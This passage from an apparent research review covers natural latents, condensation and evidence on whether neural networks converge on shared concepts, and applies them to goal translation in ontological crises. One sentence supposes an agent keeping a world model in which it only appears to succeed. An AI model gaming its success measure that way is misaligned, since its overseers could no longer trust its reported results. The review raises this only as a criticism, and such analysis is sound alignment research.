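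*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related result for a family of trained networks that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. Each model turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), called an embedding, and has another list g(y) for every possible output y. It scores each output by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and a higher score means a more probable output. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists vary enough to use every available dimension, then an invertible matrix converts one model's embeddings into the other's.

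Two models can give nearly equal probabilities even when no linear transformation comes close to relating their embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by building a second model from the first, rearranging which output goes with which direction and moving the embeddings of the inputs to match. Then they make the vectors g(y) longer and longer in both models. Both become almost certain of the same answer for every input, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The embeddings don't change as this happens, so for some rearrangements they remain far from linearly related.

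This is because KL divergence gives little weight to outcomes to which both models assign very low probabilities. Suppose that for some picture one model assigns probabilities of 99.8% to cat, 0.19% to dog and 0.01% to truck, and another swaps the figures for dog and truck. The KL divergence is less than a hundredth of a bit, but the first model places the picture much closer to dogs than to trucks, and the second does the opposite. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and prove that models close by that measure do have similar embeddings. They also found networks that classified a standard set of small photographs about equally well but had quite different embeddings.

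This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell, because a more complicated function might still recover one embedding from the other. It matters more for *finding* than for *rebinding*. Suppose a programmer had located "diamond" with a linear test in the old model. Even if the new model made almost the same predictions, the programmer couldn't assume that converting the test with a matrix would make it work there.

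### Dividing the observables

A shared division into X₁ and X₂ is easier to reach for one agent in a crisis than for two unrelated agents, because the one agent has the same cameras before and after and can divide their output by time. De Blanc assumes the sensors stay the same by treating the set of possible sensor readings as a fixed property of the agent's body.

Natural latents are often hard to find in raw readings, however. The examples in the previous section used chunks of gas, large groups of dogs and batches of flips from the same coin. An agent already needs concepts such as "dog" to divide the world that way. If the new model lacks those concepts, the two models no longer share the division. The agent can go back to individual pixels, which both models can represent, but a single pixel rarely determines anything that a goal is about. Redundancy is therefore harder to achieve with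 divisions that are more likely to survive a change of model.

Mediation is easier to satisfy but less informative. A model that describes the complete state of the world at each moment can use that state as its mediator between earlier and later observations. The theorem then guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of the entire state, which does little to help locate it. Some models have no separate latents and predict each observation directly from all the previous ones. Their mediator can be the record of everything observed so far.

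In principle, the agent could compute the latent from such a record by applying its old f₁, if it kept a copy. The theorem's most practical lesson for an agent about to change its model may be that it can still apply its old rule for recognising carbon from evidence wherever the two models predict the same evidence, even if its old definition of carbon becomes useless.

### Latents that the observables only suggest

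Redundancy is the strictest of the assumptions, and many useful latents don't satisfy it. Wentworth and Lorell hope their theory will help scientists justify factor models in psychology, which explain people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors, such as general intelligence. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) uses these models as a minimal case for studying generative neural networks. Even when researchers know how many factors there are and have ruled out rotating one set of factors into another, the test scores don't fully determine the factors' values.

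For example, a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.8 with depression would leave 36% of the variation in depression unexplained, and ten such questionnaires with independent errors would still leave about 5%. An agent whose goal was to reduce depression could split twenty questionnaires into two groups of ten and get a fairly good natural latent, but only for depression on a coarse scale. This also assumes that depression is a single hidden cause, which Demski gave reasons to doubt.

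Stochastic natural latents, which the observables needn't determine, would fit such goals better. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was supposed to connect them to deterministic ones. It claimed that any two observables with a stochastic natural latent also have a deterministic one, with errors at most about nine times as large.

This is easy to see when the errors are zero. The outcomes fall into blocks, as in the table of green and purple lines, and a stochastic natural latent can only be the block's label plus some irrelevant noise. Removing the noise leaves a deterministic latent. The approximate case relied on a lemma about resampling. According to the lemma, if we discarded a stochastic latent's value and drew a new one using only one of the observables, the new latent would be nearly as good as the old one.

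Alfred Harwood, who had devised the 36-pixel game, and Jeremy Gillen found that the proof of the lemma was wrong. It used an approximation that works only when two probabilities are close together, but they could be far apart. They also found counterexamples to the lemma, including a family in which the ratio of the new error to the old grows without limit. They searched for counterexamples to the main conjecture and found none, so it remained plausible.

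The post now opens with a notice that a step in its proof turned out to be invalid and that a new proof followed a year later. Lorell published the new proof in August 2026 after about a month of work with AI language models. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Someone who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that the proof covers that version too. In the discussion that followed, contributors reported lowering the constant to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2.

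The size of the constant makes a big difference. In the example of two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the exact bias is a stochastic natural latent with a total error of about one bit. It mediates perfectly between the batches, and for someone who has seen one batch, the other adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of up to 96 bits, but the batches share only 3.9 bits, so even a latent that is always 7 has an error of just 3.9. Sorting the share of heads into ten ranges gives a latent with a total error of about 1.4 bits. The theorem doesn't yet guarantee an error that small, but this example fits the expectation that it could.

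Even if the constant were small, the good deterministic latent that the theorem guarantees would be different from the stochastic latent the agent started with. An agent with a goal about the exact bias would have to accept a goal about the approximate bias.

### What the theorems don't say about minds

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) is the most thorough outside review of Wentworth's research, but it appeared before most of this work. It separates the natural abstraction hypothesis from what it calls the redundant information hypothesis, a particular mathematical account of what natural abstractions are. Readers had tended to conflate the two. The paper also gives formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, including the Telephone Theorem, and criticises the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

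Their distinction is still the best way to judge the 2025 paper. Mathematically, the paper is a clear advance, because it gives explicit error bounds for finitely many variables and shows why this definition is the right one for guaranteed translation.

The theorem gives much less support to the claim about minds. It assumes two agents who already have suitable latents, and doesn't show that evolution or training would produce them. To argue that they would, Wentworth and Lorell rely on separate evidence from language, human-interpretable structure in neural networks, and how easily people can merge networks.

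The paper doesn't apply its results to alignment. When a reader asked about the path to an application, an author replied that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably deeply confused, and that the plan is to finish the basic theory of agency first. That is a reasonable order for a research programme, but the question of relevance remains roughly the same as it was at the time of the 2023 review.

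### Condensation

Only natural latents translate for every Bob whose latents mediate, so a theory that protects more goals has to exclude some Bobs. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, does this by requiring both agents to organise their latents well. Demski introduced it to LessWrong in *Condensation*, where he notes that its goals and methods resemble Wentworth's. *Elementary condensation* explains the theory's claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on those concepts.

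"Well enough" is defined in terms of entropy. Each latent contributes to some set of observables. For any group of observables, we can add up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to it, counting only what each adds to the latents above it. This total is never less than the entropy of the group. In a perfect condensation, the total equals the group's entropy for every group, so describing part of the data never requires irrelevant information.

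*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters grouped into two pairs. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the 36 points together but terribly on the last point alone, because describing that point requires the other 35. A model with separate latents for the centre of each pair, the centre of each cluster and the shape the clusters share scores far better on small groups of points.

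If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same data, their concepts match in the sense that each latent, together with all the latents above it, contains the same information in both models. The agreement of two natural latents is the special case in which each model has one latent directly above all the observables. Condensation can also handle a hierarchy, so "animal", "dog" and "poodle" could each have a counterpart in the other model.

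A perfect score still requires every latent to be recoverable from any single observable it contributes to. Eisenstat's 2026 survey, *Research directions in condensation*, considers a weaker condition, which he calls almost perfect condensation. Here a latent need only be recoverable from any sufficiently large set of the observables below it. In his example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice from a collection of biased dice. One sum reveals very little about either die's bias, but many sums together reveal the biases. If the latents also affect sufficiently different sets of observables, two almost perfect condensations of the same data should match one to one.

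Eisenstat says he would like less artificial examples, but some natural ones cause problems. In a picture of a tree, the position of the tree and the shape of a branch affect overlapping regions at similar scales, so the condition that separates latents may fail. Another example is a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps left or right at random. One agent could remember where the walker was at certain times and fill in the gaps, while another remembers different times. Both descriptions are sensible, but the positions one agent remembers need not match any that the other remembers. He expects instead that a few of one agent's latents nearly determine each of the other's.

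That would often be enough for a utility function, since a goal about one position could become a goal about the three or four positions that determine it. It would be less convenient for a programmer who hoped to find a single variable labelled "diamond".

Condensation therefore relaxes the redundancy assumption but keeps the other demanding assumptions. Its agreement theorems compare two ways of organising the same probability distribution over the same list of observables. In the corridor, the four-square and five-square models still predict different results for the third press to the right, however well each model's latents are organised.

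### Programs instead of probabilities

Another approach uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X. If X₁ and X₂ are actual records of observations, both agents can share them without agreeing on how probable they were.

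*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of the central theorem and remarks that it works almost unchanged with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. Apart from small correction terms, the bound becomes

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁ : X₂|Λ) + K(Λ′|X₁) + K(Λ′|X₂)

where I(X₁ : X₂|Λ) is the number of bits that we save by compressing the two records together instead of separately, when we already have Λ. The latents are now particular strings, so nobody has to invent a joint probability distribution over the contents of two different minds. Wentworth and Lorell have a version of natural latents along these lines, named after Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction with programs. According to the author who conceded the problem with approximate agreement, this version is robust to it.

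It also improves on a weakness of the original theorem, which allowed the function from Bob's latent to Alice's to be arbitrarily complicated. Here, a small bound means that a short program does the translation. This is informative only if Λ′ is long. A short program can always print "yes", so a small bound means little if Λ′ records only whether one stone is a diamond. If Λ′ records which of a million stones are diamonds, a thousand-bit program that extracts it from Bob's latent must normally use a real rule.

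No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and a short program may take an impractically long time to run. The guarantee also applies to existing records, whereas an agent choosing an action needs to evaluate future observations.

The algorithmic version of Condensation has its own problem. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. Ideally, one latent would record the 70%, and each digit would have its own latent for whatever is unique to it. But a non-empty string is at least one bit long, while each digit carries only about 0.88 bits of information. For 1,000 digits, the separate latents would use 1,000 bits when about 880 should be enough. The theory would therefore favour either dropping the 70% or grouping the digits, even though the 70% is the only useful concept in the data.

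All these theories assume a given division into observables. A more radical proposal is to derive concepts from complete world models, treated as black boxes that turn observations into predictions. It builds on the algorithmic Markov condition, which describes the best order for compressing several strings. If the shortest way to produce four strings is to write the first, compute the second and third from it, and then compute the fourth from those two, a diagram of these steps shows how the strings are related.

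The proposal applies the same idea to the models themselves. Suppose the shortest joint description of two models consists of one program that both use, followed by a separate program for each. The shared program is then a candidate for a shared concept. In a crisis, the two models would be the agent's old one and its new one, and the method would search for calculations that both perform, even if they don't agree about atoms, pixels or groups of dogs.

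This approach is only a sketch so far. A program shared by two models could encode the concept of a strawberry, but it could just as well do arithmetic or find edges in an image. The old and new models might also reach the same answers about diamonds through entirely different calculations, in which case they would share no program for diamond.

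## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts

Researchers can look inside trained neural networks, which makes them the easiest place to check how often two models reach the same answers through different calculations. Most of the evidence comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks turn their inputs into. Comparing these lists entry by entry is pointless because the 40th number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the 40th in another's. Most studies therefore compare relations between inputs, such as whether both networks place a photograph of a diamond closer to one of quartz than to one of a bus.

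### Neighbours among pictures and captions

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that gets good enough at predicting either should learn the same model of the world that produced them. Wentworth makes a similar claim about convergence, but the paper also predicts that networks become more alike as they become more capable.

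Huh and colleagues' main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models received only the pictures, and language models only the captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's embeddings and counted how many a vision model and a language model shared. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, but never more than 16%. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

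They found a similar pattern among 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and datasets. The models that could do more tasks had more similar embeddings, while the weak ones differed from one another in many ways. Earlier studies that they survey also suggest that different networks learn similar representations. Researchers have joined the first half of one vision network to the second half of another with a simple connecting layer, and the combination still worked. Others found individual neurons in different vision models that respond to the same patterns.

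Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A common training method teaches a network to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the similarity between the embeddings of observations a and b becomes

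f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If diamonds and rings turn up together eight times as often as chance would produce, the fraction is 8. It is 8 for the captions as well as the pictures, because each picture has exactly one caption. The vision model and the language model therefore learn the same similarities.

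Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and as Huh and colleagues admit, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, partly because it depends on this one-to-one assumption. The conclusion can still hold approximately when the assumption fails. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by which ones occur together in a set of small photographs, and the result roughly matched the arrangement that language models learn from text. Both resembled how people perceive colours.

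### How much of the similarity is chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why some measures of similarity give inflated scores. First, when embeddings contain thousands of numbers and there are only 1,024 inputs to compare, many measures give even unrelated embeddings some similarity, and they give wider embeddings more. Second, researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they usually try every pair and report the best score. Deeper networks have more layers to try, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Stronger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if they had nothing more in common.

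To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best score over all layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that scores from shuffled captions rarely exceed. With a threshold of 0.4, a real score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all the similarities at once. For the best known of these, centered kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks' representations converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

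The correction may have removed a real trend along with the false one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into one of −0.85 for one family of language models, LLaMA-1. They could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without comparing the models to each other. They attribute the drop to correcting the best score over all layers. When they compared fixed layers, the CKA trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall structure is still unresolved, which seems right.

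Another re-analysis, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), tests whether the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. After the chance correction, vision and language models still shared links, and more capable models generally shared more of them. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its single nearest neighbour, so most of this overlap is the same local agreement measured again.

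You et al. also found much weaker agreement when they required shared links to have similar lengths. A 1% difference in length reduces a link's contribution by about 1% at their most tolerant setting, by 63% at the middle one, and by almost 100% at the strictest. However, most goals wouldn't require two models to match as precisely as the stricter settings do.

### Fifteen million pictures

A set of 1,024 pictures is too small to reveal fine differences between models. If it contains only two pictures of cars, both models will probably treat them as nearest neighbours, even if they represent cars very differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the comparison with much larger collections.

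| Models compared | Size of the collection | Share of nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| A vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| The same two models | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Two vision models or two language models | 1 million and 15 million | 0.35 to 0.62 |

In a large collection, the two models may choose different but sensible matches. The vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, so that the number of neighbours grew with the collection, the agreement score barely changed with size. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

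Incomplete captions don't fully explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write longer descriptions of pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, a vision model's ranking of all the distances between items matched a language model's only 51–58% as well as it matched another vision model's.

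Some of their other figures fit the coarse-and-fine explanation less well. Within single classes, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level for two vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models, or about 84% of that level. By this measure, vision and language models agreed on the details within a class almost as well as on how the classes relate.

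The two sides also disagree about whether stronger language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia captions and found that on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer followed the trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think this is because many of the captions are short and describe little of the picture. With detailed captions written by people, they found a correlation of 0.66 between 21 language models' scores on a test of general knowledge and their similarity to a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so how well a caption describes the picture seems to matter more than its length. They found no significant correlation between scores on a mathematics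 test and similarity to the vision model.

These results are compatible. Herbst and colleagues compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they measured agreement about coarse categories, and even Koepke and colleagues accept that models agree at that level. With good captions, vision and language models shared slightly over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind.

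An agent in an ontological crisis usually keeps the same sensors, so comparing two vision models is closer to its situation than comparing a vision model with a language model. But the figures for similar models may overstate how much agreement to expect. One of the pairs in the large collections was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and models from the same family share much more than the kind of input they take.

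### From neighbours to concepts

None of these scores directly measures whether two models have the same concept. Suppose two models sort pictures into exactly the same categories but order the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. If each category contains 1,250 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one model would overlap with its ten nearest in the other by 10/1,250 on average, or 0.008, which is the score Koepke and colleagues found with 15 million pictures. The real agreement is probably worse than this suggests, because most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as two slightly different crops of the same photograph. But two models can score near zero even when both have a good category for diamonds.

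Two models can also have many neighbours in common without sharing a particular concept. Both could place diamond, quartz and cut glass close together, while one groups the diamonds separately and the other has a single category for everything that sparkles. The second model would then have no separate concept of diamond for a goal about diamonds to refer to.

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, is another reason for caution. In the tests by Herbst and colleagues, its picture and text embeddings shared fewer neighbours than those of vision and language models that had never been trained together. So two models can score higher than CLIP on this measure without being trained to match pictures with captions, and that matching is closer to what a programmer would need.

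*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more philosophical version of this objection. Similar geometry doesn't determine what an embedding represents, and some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations, which become easier to find as the number of possible comparisons grows. The shuffled captions used by Gröger and colleagues address much of the worry about accidental correlations, but not the worry about what embeddings represent. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need tests that require using the representations for some task. For a diamond maximizer, a suitable test would be to locate the representation of "diamond" in one model, translate it into another, and check whether it still picks out diamonds.

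### Translating without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a test, although it translates embeddings of whole texts, not single concepts. Its program, vec2vec, learns to convert one text model's embeddings into another's. It trains on a million embeddings from each model, with no text in common, so it can match the two sets only by how the embeddings in each are arranged.

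Vec2vec translates embeddings between the two models' formats by way of a common format. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec is trained to make them indistinguishable. Two other conditions keep it from producing realistic embeddings of the wrong texts. An embedding translated into the other model's format and back should match the original, and texts that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards. De Blanc used a broadly similar approach to search for a map between two corridors.

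The table gives the share of texts for which the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any other candidate. For the ordinary text there were 8,192 candidates, so a random guess would almost never succeed.

| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia passages | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
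| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results in the first column are impressive, and hard to explain unless the models arrange ordinary text in very similar ways. They are stronger evidence of shared structure than any of the neighbour scores, although they cover only text models. Jha and colleagues also limit the conjecture they draw from these results to models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective.

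The results on medical records are more troubling for anyone who hopes to translate a goal. Vec2vec was trained only on questions and Wikipedia passages, so the failures may reflect its limited training data rather than a difference between the models. Translation between GTE and Stella works much better, but those two models were nearly compatible to begin with. On ordinary text, the correct match was the closest one even without translation.

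From Granite to GTE, the average similarity between a translation and its target was 0.85 for both tweets and medical records, but the success rate was 95% for tweets and 8% for medical records. Medical records probably resemble one another, so a translation can be close to its target and still be closer to another patient's record.

If the method could be made to work for concepts, someone who had found "diamond" in a well-understood model could look for it in a less familiar one. This would help with *finding*, but the concept would still need a reliable label in the first model, and the translation would have to work for unusual cases the translator hadn't seen.

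### One network, several lists of features

Programmers have to separate a concept from everything else in an embedding before they can label it. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long list. Features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons, and the list looks a bit like the numbered categories in Arbital's example. But Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random initial weights.

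Two autoencoders can describe the same network differently, so this doesn't show that networks have different concepts. For example, if a network represents colour as a position on a wheel, one autoencoder might describe positions using red, green and blue, and another using cyan, magenta and yellow. Both descriptions would work. The instability may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

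It still weakens one kind of evidence for convergence. If the list depends partly on luck, we learn less about what two networks share from finding a "diamond" feature in both, or from failing to find one. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report features with an obvious meaning than the many that respond to a strange mixture of things. The network may also have no single correct list of features, as we'd expect if concepts form a continuum, which Steiner suggests they might. In that case a better tool wouldn't help, and a programmer would have to choose among several reasonable versions of "diamond".

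The part of an embedding that different networks share may also be small. Herbst and colleagues tested how far they could compress embeddings before vision and language models stopped agreeing. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models' embeddings had between 1,536 and 5,120. The agreement was strongest in the later layers, but never in the last one. These results are useful to anyone searching for shared concepts, but the remaining dimensions may hold more than noise, since Koepke and colleagues found that each model kept consistent information there that the other kind of model didn't match.

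Networks can even produce the same outputs with very different internals. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kumar and colleagues, who describe networks whose outputs look fine but whose internals are disordered, and call these internals "fractured entangled representations". Nielsen and colleagues proved a related result for models that make nearly the same predictions. For example, a network might store separate, unconnected representations of diamonds in rings and diamonds in drill bits, and still answer every question about diamonds correctly. But a programmer who located "diamond" using pictures of jewellery would find only the first representation, and the machine might ignore the diamonds in drill bits.

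Some networks perform well despite having fractured concepts, which is a problem for any argument that infers shared concepts from shared abilities. Wentworth expects training to favour solutions that keep working after small changes, which should make fractured concepts less common. Good performance alone can't confirm that expectation, though the existence of some fractured networks doesn't refute it.

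### Data that people made

Even where networks agree, they may do so because they learned from overlapping data that people made. Koepke and colleagues expect vision and language models to agree on broad categories because their training data overlap on the internet. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), another study of these models, describes the data as "massive but disjoint". If that means the two kinds of model learned from separate sources, their similarity is surprising.

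The two training sets could be related even if they shared no files, because people photograph and write about many of the same things. Most diamonds in online pictures and text are cut stones in jewellery. Two models could therefore agree that a diamond is a sparkling stone in a ring, and both would be poorly equipped to recognise the grey grit on a saw blade as diamond. Their agreement would reflect what people find interesting and would be no evidence that either model had found the boundary of the natural category.

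The instruments that collect the data introduce a further bias. Ordinary cameras record roughly the light that people can see, and microphones record roughly the sounds that people can hear. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would make a model's data cover much more of the world, but people also designed the instruments that produce this data and decided what to measure with them.

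Networks also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Either habit could make networks alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. Comparing two networks with different sizes or training objectives can't rule this out if both come from the same research tradition and learned from the same internet data.

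A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that human data aren't arbitrary. People write about trees because there are trees, and other people can use their descriptions because trees have a lot in common. On this view, human text and photographs are one way the structure of the world gets into a network. Wentworth also predicts shared concepts only for minds that share an environment, so he has no reason to expect a network trained only on text about chess to have a concept of a tree.

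Both explanations predict that networks trained on the internet will have similar concepts, but they differ about networks trained on other data. If the similarity comes from the structure of the world, a network that learned about an environment through its own sensors should form many of the same concepts as one that read human descriptions of it. If the similarity comes from human selection, it should decrease as people have less influence on the data.

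*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) is a step towards such a test. A world model here is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. The paper proposes that sufficiently capable world models of the same environment will converge on a single representation, because they all must predict the same events. It tests this with DINO-WM, a method that learns how visual scenes change, and reports supporting evidence and limits that depend on the network's architecture.

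This is more relevant than another comparison of pictures and captions, since Wentworth thinks pressure to predict produces shared concepts. But if every model receives the same sort of images, their agreement doesn't show whether models with different senses would agree. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared representation contains the concepts people use. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that are good at many tasks. They see no reason for a system that predicts protein structures to have much in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

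Someone who only wants to give a present-day language model a goal may not care which explanation is right. The model has learned from people, so it probably has many human concepts. The explanation matters more for a system that learns mainly from simulations, its own experiments or games against itself. If the agreement comes from human data, it could disappear when a machine starts to discover things that nobody has written about.

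Wentworth and Lorell use the similarity between AI systems as evidence that shared concepts are normal, despite the warning against applying their theorems directly to language models. This is consistent, because language models can support the broad hypothesis even if the theorems don't describe them well. Counting shared neighbours doesn't test mediation or redundancy, so these experiments can't confirm the theorems, and their low scores can't refute them. But if agreement between networks counts in favour of the broad hypothesis, then fractured representations and the mismatch between vision and language models must count against it.

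## Whether concepts survive a better theory

Two networks could have the same concepts today and both lose them as they learn more. In 1770, most European chemists agreed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and within about thirty years nearly all had given up the idea. Their agreement would not have helped an agent with a goal about phlogiston. A concept can also last without anyone else having it. The player in Harwood's 36-pixel game who needs the concept "top half" could keep it forever, even though the player who cares about the rim never forms it.

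Convergence means that different minds have the same concepts at one time, and persistence means that one mind keeps a concept as its model improves. An ontological crisis is a failure of persistence, but most of the evidence from trained networks concerns convergence. One argument links the two by treating an agent before and after a change of model as two minds in the same world. It works only if minds can converge even when one knows much more than the other. The chemists of 1770 and 1800 had the same kind of brain, and some were the same people, but only the earlier ones used phlogiston to explain fire.

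Some evidence for convergence counts against persistence. Huh and colleagues found that capable vision models have similar representations, while those of weak models differ in many ways. If networks start with different representations and converge on roughly the same one, most of them must change a lot along the way, and a goal defined in an early version's concepts would have to survive that change. The finding is more encouraging about later changes, since a network that has already reached the shared representation should be less likely to move away from it.

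### Kinds of change

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (University of Tartu), Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. The table lists the thesis's main kinds of change, with its examples. The thesis predates Wentworth's hypothesis, so the last column gives this report's own judgment of how far the hypothesis should help.

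| Kind of change | Example | What links the old concept to the new model | Should natural abstraction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer grain | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A bridge law, which states what the old term amounts to in the new model | Yes |
| Multiple realizability | Pain in a human brain and in a chimpanzee's | No single law, because many physical states produce the same result | Yes, if the cases have enough in common |
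| Incommensurability | Mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | Only the evidence that both theories explain | Partly |
| Environmental context | An agent that promotes economic growth learns how big the universe is | The concept is intact, but its importance seems to shrink | No |
| Social context | "Person" in a society with slavery and in one without | Changes in how people speak and behave | Doubtful |
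| Warrantless goal | Killing witches to get rid of disease | Almost nothing | It can explain the failure but can't supply a new goal |

Pärnpuu considers multiple realizability harder than a simple change of grain, because an agent can't rely on one bridge law. For natural abstractions, it should be about as easy as a change of grain, because a natural abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail and so doesn't depend on one arrangement of it. For example, countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature.

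The thesis takes incommensurability from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that a new universal theory replaces the whole ontology of the old one. Mass is a good example. In Newton's physics an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed. In relativity two quantities have some claim to the name. One is the rest mass m, which also ignores speed, and the other is

m / √(1 − v²/c²)

which grows with the speed v and has no upper limit as v approaches the speed of light, c. At a tenth of the speed of light the two differ by 0.5%, and for an airliner by less than one part in a trillion. An agent that had to keep its cargo's mass constant could ignore the difference. An agent that had to give a particle as much mass as possible could not, because on one reading it should build an accelerator.

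On Feyerabend's view, such theories have only the evidence in common. A goal may still carry over from one theory to the other, because the translation theorem starts from agreement about evidence. Newton's and Einstein's theories, for example, predict nearly the same readings on any kitchen scale.

A change of environmental context is a different problem because the agent doesn't lose any concepts. It still knows what driving someone to work means, but the effect looks negligible compared with the whole universe. Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its goal under both models and keep whichever gives the higher success rate. That seems risky, because an agent could raise its measured success by keeping a model in which it only appears to succeed. Pärnpuu also warns that an evaluation that goes wrong might still produce results, but skewed ones.

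### Temperature, water and jade

Temperature, which is approximately a natural latent, is the easiest case. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motion of molecules, gives de Blanc's agent a bridge law. In a simple gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The agent can calculate the old quantity from the new model, so a goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees carries over unchanged.

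Even here some goals would go wrong. Physicists now define temperature by how fast a system's entropy S rises as its energy E increases:

1/T = dS/dE

The atomic nuclei in some crystals have a maximum energy in a magnetic field. Close to that maximum, adding energy reduces the number of possible arrangements, so entropy falls and the temperature, T, is negative. A system at a negative temperature is hotter than any system at a positive one, because heat flows out of it into anything at a positive temperature that it touches. An agent trying to make T as small a number as possible would therefore have to add energy to the crystal, while an agent trying to make the crystal as cold as possible would remove it. Before negative temperatures were discovered, nobody could have told these two goals apart.

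The concept of water also survived, even though some predictions about it changed. Until the 1780s chemists generally took water to be an element, so they would not have expected anyone to split it into two gases. The new theory predicts that an electric current will split water into two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen, and it does. The old and new models give different predictions for that experiment but the same predictions for how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. An agent that had to fill a reservoir could use those shared predictions to identify the same liquid and keep filling the reservoir.

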